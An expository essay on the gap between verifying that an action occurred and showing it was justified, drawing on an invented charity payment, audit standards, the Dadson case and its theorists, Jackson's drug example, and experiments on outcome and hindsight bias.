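# Whether verifying that an action occurred establishes that it was justified

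## What it means to verify an action and to justify it

Verifying an action means establishing that it took place, using evidence that other people can inspect. Justifying it means showing that it was right, or at least reasonable. Auditors, courts and engineers verify actions mostly with records (audit trails), which a person or a program writes during the action or just after it. Justifying an action takes more than a record, because it depends on what the person knew when she acted and on the standard used to judge her.

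Suppose a charity's treasurer pays a supplier's invoice for £40,000. In one case, she has matched the invoice to a purchase order and seen nothing odd. In the other, she has just read a warning from the bank that someone is running a fraud under this supplier's name, and she pays anyway. The purchase order is on file in both cases, and the accounting software records the same date, payee, amount and user name in the ledger. Nobody who has only that ledger entry can tell which case occurred. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves the general form of this for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf.

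### Six questions about one payment

A trustee who asks whether the payment was all right may be asking any of six things:

1. Did it happen? (occurrence)
2. Who did it?
3. Did someone entitled to allow it give permission beforehand? (authorisation)
4. Did it agree with the charity's stated rules? (compliance)
5. Was the decision reasonable on the information at the time, meaning what the treasurer knew or could have known when she paid?
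6. Did it turn out well?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not establish a yes to the next. The bank statement shows that £40,000 left the account on the right day, but not who made the payment. The ledger line has the treasurer's user name, but a colleague may know her password. Zhao describes the same gap in an email system, where a mail gateway's log shows a message leaving an account that an agent and a person could both have used. The sender stays unknown until another record identifies them.

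Even if the treasurer made the payment, she may have lacked permission. If the charity lets her pay up to £25,000 alone but requires the finance director's signature above that, her password may let her send £40,000, but she isn't authorised to do so without that signature. For this reason, many organisations have one person approve a payment and another make it, and store the approval where the payer cannot create or change it.

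If the director did sign, the payment had permission, but it could still break another of the charity's rules, such as one requiring two references for any new supplier. A payment can also comply with the rules without being sensible, and vice versa. Suppose the rules require a signature, an order on file for the same amount, and payment within thirty days. The treasurer meets all three requirements in both histories, but in one of them she has sent money to someone she had good grounds to think was a fraudster. If she had held the invoice past the thirtieth day while she phoned the supplier, she would have broken the rule but acted sensibly.

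Whether she decided reasonably depends on what she knew, or could and should have known. If the bank's warning was sitting unopened in her inbox, she did not know of it, but a reviewer may fairly ask why she had not looked.

Philosophers have a related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the person herself takes to favour it and which guide her. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject has a man called Galahad, busy with something wholly pointless out of false beliefs and crazy desires: his reasons explain what he is doing and do nothing to justify it. If the treasurer typed "urgent, supplier is chasing" beside the payment, an auditor could verify that she typed it. The auditor would still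 have to decide whether it was her real reason, and whether it was a good one. (Whether an action needs support from the facts themselves or only from what the actor knew is an old dispute. "Reasonable" here always means reasonable on the information at the time.)

### A good decision and a good outcome

People often judge a decision by how it turned out. The firmest objection to this comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty by reasoning explicitly about alternatives, probabilities and values. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, named the field. According to Matheson (2026), in *Engineering Good Decisions*, someone at a General Electric seminar asked Howard whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said of course it could, then spent the night wondering how.

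Howard and Abbas, in the textbook *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, call the distinction between a decision and its outcome the most important in the field. They argue that the quality of a decision depends only on the thought and analysis that went into it, and that later events cannot change it: "Good decisions never become bad; bad decisions never become good." In Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*, Howard applies the same point to reviewers, saying that they cannot rate a decision by its result.

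Suppose the treasurer could ring the supplier before paying, which would take a day, expose any fraud, and cost the charity an £800 late fee if the invoice is genuine. If *p* is the probability, given what she knows, that the invoice is fraudulent, then paying at once has an expected loss of £40,000 × *p*, and ringing first has an expected loss of £800 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is just under 2 per cent.

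| What she knows | *p* | Expected loss if she pays now | Expected loss if she rings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matches the order, no warning | 1 in 1,000 | £40 | £799 |
| She has read the fraud warning | 1 in 10 | £4,000 | £720 |

The treasurer should pay if there is no warning and ring if there is one. If she ignores a warning and pays, the money still reaches a real supplier nine times in ten, and the trustees never hear of her bad decision. A careful treasurer still loses £40,000 once in a thousand times, through no fault of her own.

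Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022) quotes the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser, who says that good decisions raise the chance of good outcomes but cannot ensure them. Someone who keeps deciding well will still get better outcomes over many decisions. The article also gives an example of a bad decision with a good outcome, in which a man drives home very drunk and hits nothing. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses an example from poker, where the correct play is the one with the best chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51 per cent. A player who makes the correct play at those odds will lose almost half the time. Poker players use the term "resulting" to criticize judging a play by how the hand turned out.

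The same guide cites writers on management who go further and call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality". This is right only for a reviewer who already knows everything the treasurer knew. Suppose a trustee has only the ledger line and thinks the two histories equally likely. If the supplier then proves to be a fraud, the chance that the treasurer had read the warning rises, on the numbers above, from 50 per cent to about 99, because fraud is a hundred times more likely in that history. If nothing goes wrong, the chance falls only slightly, to about 47 per cent. So a bad outcome can be good evidence about what somebody knew, and a reason to find out. Once the trustee knows what the treasurer knew, the outcome adds no further evidence about whether the treasurer chose well.

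A second difficulty with Howard's position, or at least with a careless reading of it, is that if only the quality of the thinking counts, a treasurer who reasons flawlessly from the three facts on her desk has decided well even if she never opens her post. The National Academies guide addresses this by listing "factual competence", which includes gathering the information one needs, among the marks of a good decision. It also lists adaptivity, the readiness to change course when new information comes in. A treasurer who matched the invoice on Monday and read the warning on Tuesday would not be adaptive if she let Monday's check stand.

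### What auditors test, and what they leave alone

Financial auditors have exact terms for what they check when verifying that an action occurred. The terms come from *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on finding where accounts may be wrong. ACCA, an accountancy body, reproduces the definitions for its students. Occurrence means that the transactions in an organisation's books happened and belong to that organisation. Completeness means that every transaction that should be in the books is there.

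Occurrence and completeness sound alike, but auditors test them in opposite directions. To test occurrence, the auditor picks an entry in the ledger, such as the £40,000 line, and looks for the invoice, the order and the bank's confirmation. To test completeness, she picks payments from the bank statement and looks for each one in the ledger. The direction matters because a missing entry can never turn up in a sample of entries. If the treasurer had made a second payment and kept it out of the books, every occurrence test could pass and the ledger would still be misleading.

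Sometimes an auditor has no paper documents to start from. The AUASB (2020), which issues the Australian version of the standard, gives the example of a telephone company. Nobody can observe past calls, so an auditor cannot check the revenue by inspecting transactions alone. She instead tests whether the company's system captures the start and end of each call correctly and passes them to billing, so her confidence in the record depends on her confidence in that system.

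ACCA lists four more properties that auditors check in transactions: accuracy, cut-off (the right accounting period), classification and presentation. None of them concerns whether the organisation was wise to enter into the transaction. An auditor could properly confirm all six for the £40,000 payment in both histories and sign off both ledgers. Auditors do have to record reasons for their own judgements. Under the AUASB text, they may need fuller documentation to support the rationale for difficult judgements, enough for an experienced auditor new to the engagement to follow the work. Where the evidence conflicts, the file may include how they weighed it. An ordinary ledger entry has no comparable record of reasons unless somebody decided in advance to write them down.

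### Where the record is enough

A record is enough to settle whether someone complied with a rule when every condition of the rule is a fact of the kind that the record holds. Suppose a charity must file its accounts by a certain date, and the regulator's register holds the accounts with a time stamp two days earlier. The rule requires only that the charity file the accounts and do so on time, and the register records both facts. If the register is reliable, it establishes that the charity complied.

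One authentic entry in the register is enough to show that the charity filed on time. But to find it in breach for never filing, the regulator needs to know that the register is complete, since a clerk could have lost the entry.

Records alone cannot show whether someone followed a rule that contains a word like "reasonable" or "genuine". If the charity's rule is that the treasurer must take reasonable care to confirm that a supplier is real, the ledger does not show whether the treasurer's care was reasonable. Zhao draws a similar line for AI agents, arguing that matching logs can settle whether a person approved an email to a given recipient with a given attachment, but not whether the email complied with a rule against disclosing identifying information.

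Organisations often rewrite rules to make compliance easier to verify. "Take reasonable care" becomes "ring the supplier on the number in the contract and log the call", which an auditor can check in a minute. This is often worthwhile, but a treasurer can make the call, log it, and ignore the supplier's hesitation. The log would establish that the treasurer followed the new rule, but it would be little evidence that they took reasonable care.

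Establishing whether an action complied with a rule does not establish whether it was justified. A charity can send its accounts to the regulator on time even though they are false, and a charity that sends them late may have an excellent reason, such as its only bookkeeper being in hospital.

The occurrence of an action is not enough to justify the decision behind it, and it is not necessary either. In the second history, the treasurer could have read the warning and held the payment. That would have been the right decision, and the ledger would have contained no entry for it. Howard and Abbas insist that doing nothing is always an alternative. They recall that Warren Buffett, when asked about his worst decision, named the things he could have done but didn't, which had cost billions. A list of trades would not include them. A sound decision can also fail to become an action. If the careful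 treasurer presses "send" and the bank's system drops the transfer, her decision is as good as it would have been had the money arrived.

### Before, during and after

Someone has to do the judging that the ledger leaves undone, and there are three places where that judgement can sit.

Someone other than the actor can review an action before it happens. A finance director who reads the invoice and the order before she signs is doing this prior review, and she is the only reviewer who can keep the money in the account. Her review is worth more if nobody could undo the payment later. Howard and Abbas contrast changing one's mind about a film at the multiplex with amputating a leg, and a transfer to a competent fraudster is closer to the amputation. Prior review takes time on every payment, including the great majority that are fine, and a signature doesn't prove that the director understood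 what she signed.

The person acting can judge at the time whether the action is justified. A treasurer, for example, knows better than anyone what she has read before deciding, but she may be in a hurry or have an interest in the answer. If she writes down her reasons as she decides, later readers have something to examine, though it is still her own account. The National Academies guide reports that experienced heads of transport agencies value a good process partly because their decisions must later stand up to scrutiny from legislators and the press.

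A later reviewer, such as the auditor who arrives the following spring, can also judge whether an action was justified. She can draw on bank statements, emails and interviews that nobody had assembled on the day of the payment. By then she also knows whether the supplier was real, which the treasurer did not, and she has to work out how the payment looked to someone without that knowledge.

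## The constable who shot a thief: facts or known reasons

A later reviewer sometimes finds a fact that favours the actor but that the actor didn't know. In R v Dadson (1850), English judges had to decide whether such a fact could justify what the actor did. *Top Cover*, the magazine of the Police Firearms Officers Association, recounts the case in a history of armed policing. George Dadson, a parish constable at Cranbrook in Kent, was watching a copse from which people had been stealing wood. William Walters came out carrying some, Dadson called on him to stop, and Walters ran. Dadson shot him in the leg.

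A constable could lawfully shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had at least two previous convictions. Walters had many convictions for theft, which made him a felon, but Dadson learned this only later. The assize court at Maidstone found Dadson guilty of wounding with intent to cause grievous bodily harm. He appealed, arguing that Walters was in fact a felon. The judges upheld the conviction, and in March 1851 Dadson was sentenced to five days in prison.

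In *Justifications and Reasons*, Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, quotes Mr Justice Erle's reasoning that the shot was not justified because the wounded man had not committed "a felony known to the prisoner at the time when he fired". Gardner finds two conditions in this reasoning. The man had to be a felon, and the constable had to know or at least believe this when he fired. Only the first condition held in Dadson's case. Walters already had his convictions when Dadson shot him, and a clerk with the court's books could have confirmed them that same day, but they did not justify the shot because Dadson had not heard of them.

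Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubts that criminal lawyers can document any real case of this kind apart from Dadson. They have argued about such cases for more than forty years anyway, because the cases raise the question of whether the rightness of an act depends partly on the actor's state of mind. Such cases are probably common outside the criminal courts. A finance director who signs a genuine invoice without reading it is in much the same position as Dadson.

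### The case for the facts

Paul Robinson, an American professor of criminal law, is the best-known defender of the view that Walters's convictions were enough. In *Competing Theories of Justification*, Robinson (1996) calls this the "deeds" theory. An act that the law normally forbids is justified if it prevents a greater harm or advances a greater good, whatever the actor believes. Part of his case is that the public must be able to learn from criminal law what they may do. If the law permits constables to shoot fleeing felons, then it permitted the shooting of Walters. Adding a condition about Dadson's state of mind makes the rule harder to understand.

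Westen, who sides with Robinson, argues that the facts view still allows a person with a wicked motive to be punished when facts unknown to that person justify the act. In an example he takes from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder a business rival, and killing him was the only way to prevent it. On the facts view, Jill did not commit murder, because the killing was justified. But she did commit attempted murder, because she did everything she thought necessary to kill a man without justification. Both sides therefore agree that Jill deserves punishment but disagree about which crime she committed. The difference can affect her sentence, because legal systems everywhere punish at least some failed attempts less severely than completed crimes.

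Westen borrows his reason for the lighter sentence from Plato's *Laws*. Someone who tries to kill and fails deserves as much punishment as someone who succeeds, but the community may punish him less because it feels relief instead of grief. Jill's community should also feel relief, since her shot saved the rival. Westen makes the same point with Jack, who maliciously sets fire to Jane's cornfield as a forest fire approaches. Jack doesn't know about the forest fire, but his fire makes a firebreak that saves the town. If firefighters had burned the same field to make a firebreak, the town would have treated them as heroes.

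Steinhoff finds this incoherent, arguing that if killing Earl was justified, the same act cannot also be an unjustified attempt at murder. Westen replies that an attempt is a crime of intent, so what must be justified is what the person meant to do, and later events cannot change whether it was. He imagines a shopkeeper who shoots to kill a fleeing shoplifter, knowing that the law forbids it, and misses. The shot brings the police, who notice a fire in a nearby apartment house, and many families survive as a result, but the shopkeeper is still guilty of attempted murder.

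This reply removes the contradiction, but a court still needs evidence of what Jill believed to convict her of anything. On the facts view, that evidence bears on whether she committed an attempt, not on whether she was justified.

Robinson also appeals to public opinion. In *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, Robinson and Darley (1998) studied lay people's judgements experimentally and concluded that these fit the deeds theory and not its rival. This supports the deeds theory if criminal law should match what the public finds just, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks the public could be wrong.

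### The case for the actor's reasons

George Fletcher, another American criminal lawyer, answered Robinson in 1975 in "The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason". He held that a person must know of the justifying facts to benefit from them. Gardner later argued for a stricter version, in which an act is justified only if there really was a sufficient reason for it and the person acted for that reason. His "guiding" and "explanatory" reasons correspond closely to the normative and motivating reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

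He starts from the claim that wounding a man, unlike a harmless act, needs justification because there are real reasons against it. Those reasons still count for something even when better ones outweigh them. Reasons can affect what people do only by motivating them, so a person who wants to do what the reasons favour should always act for at least one reason that the opposing reasons do not defeat.

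Dadson might cite the convictions. They were a good reason to shoot, but he did not shoot because of them, so a judge still has to ask why he did. If his actual reason was good enough, it justifies the shot without the convictions, and if it was not, they cannot make up for it.

Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, objected to the Dadson decision because, he said, the law governs "conduct, not purity of intention". Gardner replies that he does not require purity. In a brief restatement of *Justifications and Reasons*, he says that someone may mow the lawn just because it is a nice day, without thinking about the length of the grass or the exercise. One undefeated reason is enough, even if it is trivial. But the good reasons for mowing do not justify someone who mows at daybreak to annoy neighbours who do not deserve it.

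When the law prohibits an act, it rules out in advance nearly every reason for doing it. Defences allow a few of those reasons, such as self-defence or the prevention of crime. In Dadson's case, the law accepted stopping a felon as a reason to shoot, but not stopping a petty thief.

For Gardner, the constable would have had to know about the convictions and also shoot because of them. If he had known about them but fired to settle a grudge, he would not have been justified. The judges in Dadson did not have to consider this, since Dadson did not know about the convictions and so could not have acted on them. Gardner cites R v Thain, a Northern Irish case from 1985, as one where the distinction between beliefs and reasons became pivotal.

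There is also a view on which only the actor's side matters. *Testing Competing Theories* describes a "reasons" theory that gives a defence to anyone who acts for the right reason, even if she is mistaken about the facts. Gardner rejects that as well, because he requires the facts and the reason to match. The three views give different verdicts on four constables who shoot a fleeing thief:

| The constable | Facts alone (Robinson) | Actor's reasons alone | Both (Gardner) |
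|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the thief is a felon and fires for that reason | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Knows it but fires out of a grudge | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Does not know it, as with Dadson | Justified, but perhaps guilty of an attempt | Not justified | Not justified |
| Reasonably believes it but is wrong | Not justified, perhaps excused | Justified | Not justified, perhaps excused |

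The difference between "justified" and "excused" matters in practice because, according to *Justification*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, a person may lawfully defend himself against an excused attack but not against a justified one. If the facts alone decide whether the shooting was justified, then Walters had no right to resist the constable, even though the constable did not know about his convictions.

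Gardner concedes to Robinson that reasons are fundamentally there to guide what people do, not what motivates them. He also says that his principle about acting for an undefeated reason is sound because following it makes people more likely to do what the reasons favour. Dadson did what the reasons favoured without following the principle. A defender of the facts view can say that Dadson reasoned badly but acted rightly. Gardner can reply that justifying oneself means defending one's own choice, and that Dadson has no defence of his. Both descriptions are accurate, and the two sides disagree mainly about which should decide the charge. Anthony Duff, another theorist of criminal law, has said that the debate seems "irresoluble", according to the abstract of *Unwitting Justification*.

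### Having good grounds and using them

Philosophers who study knowledge make a similar distinction about beliefs. Suppose a detective has a suspect's fingerprints from a safe. She has propositional justification for believing him guilty, which means she has good grounds for the belief whether or not she holds it. If she believes him guilty because of the fingerprints, her belief also has doxastic justification. If she believes it because she distrusts his face, her belief lacks doxastic justification, even if it is true.

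The basing relation is the link between a belief and the ground on which someone holds it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. On a common account it is causal, so the ground must produce or sustain the belief. The abstract of *Skepticism About Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) likewise lists doxastic justification among the phenomena that essentially involve facts about causes and history.

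A rough test of whether the detective relied on a ground is to remove it and see whether she becomes less confident. If the laboratory withdraws the fingerprint match and her confidence drops, she was probably relying on it. If her confidence stays the same, she probably wasn't. The test can fail when she has two grounds. If a witness also saw the suspect at the safe, that may be enough to keep her confident, even though she had relied on the fingerprints too.

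Fassio (2019), in *Justification, Conformity, and the Norm of Belief*, connects the debate about justified action with the one about justified belief. Many philosophers hold that the basic norm for belief is knowledge and that conforming to this norm is enough to justify a belief. Fassio argues that the belief is justified only if the believer conforms for sufficient undefeated reasons. This is close to what Gardner requires of actions.

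A file has the same limits as the detective's desk. Suppose the charity's treasurer holds back the £40,000 payment, and the file contains the bank's letter warning of fraud. The letter shows that the evidence was available to her. She may have quarrelled with the supplier and never opened it, so a reviewer who naturally assumes that she held the payment because of the warning could be wrong. A log showing that someone opened the letter under her user name is some evidence that she read it, but it does not show that the warning was her reason for holding the payment.

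Records can more easily rule out a reason than show that a person acted on it. If the treasurer held the payment on Tuesday and the warning arrived on Wednesday, the warning was not her reason. Dadson's case was easy in the same way, because he learned of the convictions after he had fired. If the warning came first, the reviewer can look for a note made at the time, compare how the treasurer treated other invoices with and without a warning, or ask the treasurer. But people sometimes give the reasons they would like to have had. There is similar doubt about reasons that an AI model writes down beside its actions, or that a public agency gives only after someone has challenged its decision.

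### The doctor and the three drugs

Dadson did not realise that he was missing an important fact, but people often know they are missing one and have to act anyway. Jackson (1991) gives a well-known example in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. A doctor can prescribe one of three drugs for a patient's minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

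She should obviously prescribe A. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Jackson's, that no improvement is worth 0, relief 8, a complete cure 10 and death −1,000. If A is sure to bring relief, it is worth 8. B and C each have an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495. The doctor would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that B was the cure for it to be the better choice.

Yet the doctor also knows that A is not the best drug for this patient, because either B or C would cure him. Suppose B would. Then she ought to prescribe B given all the facts, but A given her evidence. These are correct answers to different questions.

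A reasonable choice can be one that has no chance of being the best given all the facts. In Jackson's case, drugs B and C each have an even chance of being the best choice and drug A has none, yet the doctor should prescribe A because a mistake with B or C would be so bad. We therefore can't connect the facts to known reasons by saying that a reasonable person does whatever is most likely to be best given all the facts.

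Jackson was defending decision-theoretic consequentialism, the view that people should choose actions likely to lead to good outcomes. He argued that it can allow people to favour their friends and family, because they can better predict what will help those they know well. Someone who prefers to judge by the facts can say that the doctor really ought to prescribe B and that nobody should blame her for failing to. This is consistent, but it does not help the doctor, because she cannot follow the advice to prescribe whichever drug is the cure.

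Suppose a second doctor prescribes B on a hunch and cures the patient. The facts favoured her choice, and her motive was good, since she wanted him to get better. But she took an even chance of killing him to clear up his skin. A reviewer who checked only the result and the motive would find nothing wrong. He would have to compare her choice with the evidence she had to see the fault.

### What a reviewer has to establish

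If the facts determine whether an action was justified, the reviewer has to establish what was true when the person acted, and she may use any evidence found since. In Dadson's case, she would look up Walters's convictions and confirm that he was running away with stolen wood. She would not need to interview Dadson unless she also wanted to know whether he was guilty of an attempt.

In other cases she has to know what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. A laboratory could settle this for drugs B and C, but usually nobody can observe what another choice would have led to. This is one reason to doubt that the facts can always supply a standard. Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, calls the foundations of objective consequentialism, which judges acts by their actual consequences, "highly dubious". One repair he considers is to judge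 consequences by probabilities based on evidence.

If justification depends on the actor's evidence, the reviewer has to work out what information the actor had at the time and ignore the result. By this standard Dadson's shot was unjustified, since as far as he knew Walters was an ordinary wood thief. Working out what the actor knew is much easier if the record shows when each document reached the person who decided, not just when someone filed it.

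Gardner's standard requires the reviewer to establish both that a sufficient reason existed and that the person acted for it. She can often check the first with documents. She usually has to infer the second from notes, timing, past behaviour and the person's own account. She should report that inference separately and say how strong it is.

The standard she should use depends on why she is asking. A hospital deciding which drug to stock next year needs to know whether B or C was the cure. If it is deciding whether to keep the doctor who prescribed B on a hunch, it needs to know what the doctor had read before prescribing it.

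## Experiments on judging a decision by its result

To judge a decision on the information available at the time, a reviewer has to ignore how it turned out. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this by showing them the same decision with different results. The best-known tests are the five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). Baron and Hershey gave undergraduates short accounts of decisions other people had made under uncertainty, including the odds and the result, and asked how good the thinking was.

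### Surgery and gambles

In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up work he enjoys because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated decisions in 15 medical cases from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. The instructions reminded the students to evaluate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. The cases included seven matched pairs, each with one version that had a good result and one that had a bad result. Each student saw both versions,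 placed far apart in the booklet. In one pair, a physician's choice to operate on a man received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven pairs, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

Some of the pairs concerned a choice that could not have been wrong. A patient has disease A or disease B, with equal probability, and the physician must pick one of two tests to find out which. Surgery always cures A but cures B only a third of the time. Test 1 detects 92 per cent of A cases and 80 per cent of B cases, and test 2 detects 86 and 98 per cent. If treating the wrong disease cures nobody, the patient's chance of a cure is the same either way:

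- Test 1: ½ × 0.92 + ½ × 0.80 × ⅓ = 59.3 per cent
- Test 2: ½ × 0.86 + ½ × 0.98 × ⅓ = 59.3 per cent

The physician always picked test 1. The students rated this choice slightly below 0 when the patient recovered, which is about right, and at about −1.3 when the patient did not.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. All seven had still rated the successes higher, and so had all four students who believed the result had not influenced them.

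A student might suspect that a physician knows more than a written case includes. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey gave another 40 students decisions about money in which a fair roulette wheel determined the result. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated his decision to take the $200 lower when the gamble would have won (9.3) than when it would have lost (15.1).

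In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told students that the physician only gave advice, that hospital staff performed the operation, and that nobody could have found out anything more. These instructions were meant to rule out other legitimate reasons for considering the result. Baron and Hershey also excluded ratings from anyone who thought the result should count. Good results still raised ratings by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale, equivalent to about 0.3 on the first experiment's scale. This was less than half the effect in the first experiment, which suggests that part of the original difference arose because students inferred something about the physician's knowledge or skill from the result. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students and partly different cases.

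In the fifth experiment, students imagined a partner choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the partner tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is short of reds, but not after a red one. The partner who lost had therefore decided better than the partner who won. Even so, 13 students became more willing to let the winning partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. With the losing partner, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half the students in each group did not change their minds.

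Students could also be wrong about a decision for reasons unrelated to its result. In the second experiment, a woman has a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20 per cent. An X-ray detects 80 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy patients. Even a positive X-ray would raise the probability to only 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 per cent, so the X-ray cannot change what they do. Students rated the decision to X-ray 16.8 when the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 when she had cancer. They rated the correct decision, to skip the X-ray, −1.0 when she was healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. The result affected their ratings less than their mistaken preference for the X-ray did, so hiding the result would have removed only the smaller error.

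### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect reliably. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 adults recruited online. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each participant read only one version of the case, as a real reviewer would, and had to answer questions about the facts before rating the decision.

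| Who decided, and the result | Baron and Hershey | Aiyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physician, success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician, death or failure | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient, success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Patient, death or failure | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large. The replication found a *d* of 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the original students could remember and repeat their earlier ratings, and many said they did. The questions about the facts may also have drawn attention to the result, since one of them asked whether the operation had succeeded. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision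 evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and counts it as a success.

One result differed from 1988. Most of the original students who answered the question thought the result should not count. In the replication, participants rated whether it should count from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people said that it should not. They still rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96, a *d* of 0.64 with a wide margin of error. (The paper's discussion describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, which reverses its own results.)

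So most participants in the 2023 experiment weren't breaking a rule they accepted. They may have thought that a result is part of what makes a decision good, or that it is evidence of how good the decision was. Because they were asked after giving their rating, they may also have been defending it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Some participants objected that the patient, not the physician, should have decided. More participants made this objection after a failure than after a success, which may partly explain why a bad result lowered ratings more when the physician decided than when the patient did.

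### Anaesthetists and the same care

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the outcome of a case affected how 112 practising anaesthetists judged the care. They took 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia, some temporarily and some permanently. They then wrote a second version of each case, changing only the injury, so that a plausible permanent injury replaced a temporary one or the reverse. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011), a summary from the American government's health research agency, adds that the cases covered eight recognised classes of complication.

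The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study, and each saw only one version of a case. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. When Caplan and his co-workers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one, it rose by 28 points. The shift was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

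The cases came from a project that studied closed malpractice claims. Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, reports how Frederick Cheney later explained the results to an international meeting on anaesthetic safety. In a related study, pairs of reviewers had independently read the same claim files. Their agreement about the care was only slight when the injury was temporary and fair to good when it was permanent, but the higher agreement might only mean that both reviewers were reacting to the injury. An organisation that takes agreement between experts as a sign of accuracy could therefore be misled in the cases that matter most to it. Cheney proposed practice guidelines as a remedy, though he admitted they would be expensive to write.

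The study of anaesthetists is better evidence about professional practice than the student experiments, but weaker evidence that the reviewers made a mistake. Case summaries are incomplete, so a reviewer might reasonably suspect that a patient with permanent brain damage went without oxygen for longer than the notes suggest. This suspicion alone probably does not explain a 30-point change, particularly since reviewers could have answered that the care was impossible to judge.

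Outcomes do not always affect doctors' judgments so strongly. In a survey about malpractice cases, researchers asked primary care physicians and specialists whether a patient should have gone to a specialist. Changing the patient's outcome hardly affected the answers, but changing the symptoms affected them substantially. The outcome may have mattered less because the doctors were judging one specific action rather than the overall quality of care.

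### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias. Suppose the charity's treasurer had no warning, paid the £40,000 invoice, and the supplier turned out to be a fraud. A trustee who says that anyone could have seen it coming shows hindsight bias, because he overestimates how predictable the fraud was. Another trustee shows outcome bias if he accepts that the chance of fraud was 1 in 1,000 but still calls the payment a bad decision because the money was lost. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their cases to isolate outcome bias, though in practice a reviewer can show both.

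*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint, describes the 1975 experiment that established hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group did not learn the ending. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as the true one.

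Fischhoff had students read a passage about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimate the chance of each outcome. Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who were told that the British had won said the facts in the passage had made the chance 57 per cent. The estimates for a Gurkha victory were 21 per cent among students who were not told the ending and 38 per cent among those who were told that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events, students rated an ending as more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

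The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated this sentence among the most relevant in the passage, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it much lower. Similarly, a person who goes through a treasurer's emails after a fraud may see significance in a message that looked routine when it arrived. Hindsight can therefore affect which evidence goes into a file if the person who assembles it already knows the ending.

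Fischhoff next asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. This reduced the average shift only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Another group had to guess the estimates of students who did not know the outcome, and they were off by 8.7 points. A later reviewer has a similar task, because they must work out how likely a danger looked to somebody else. So do judges who rule on a search after learning what the police found, and viewers of police video who know how an encounter ended.

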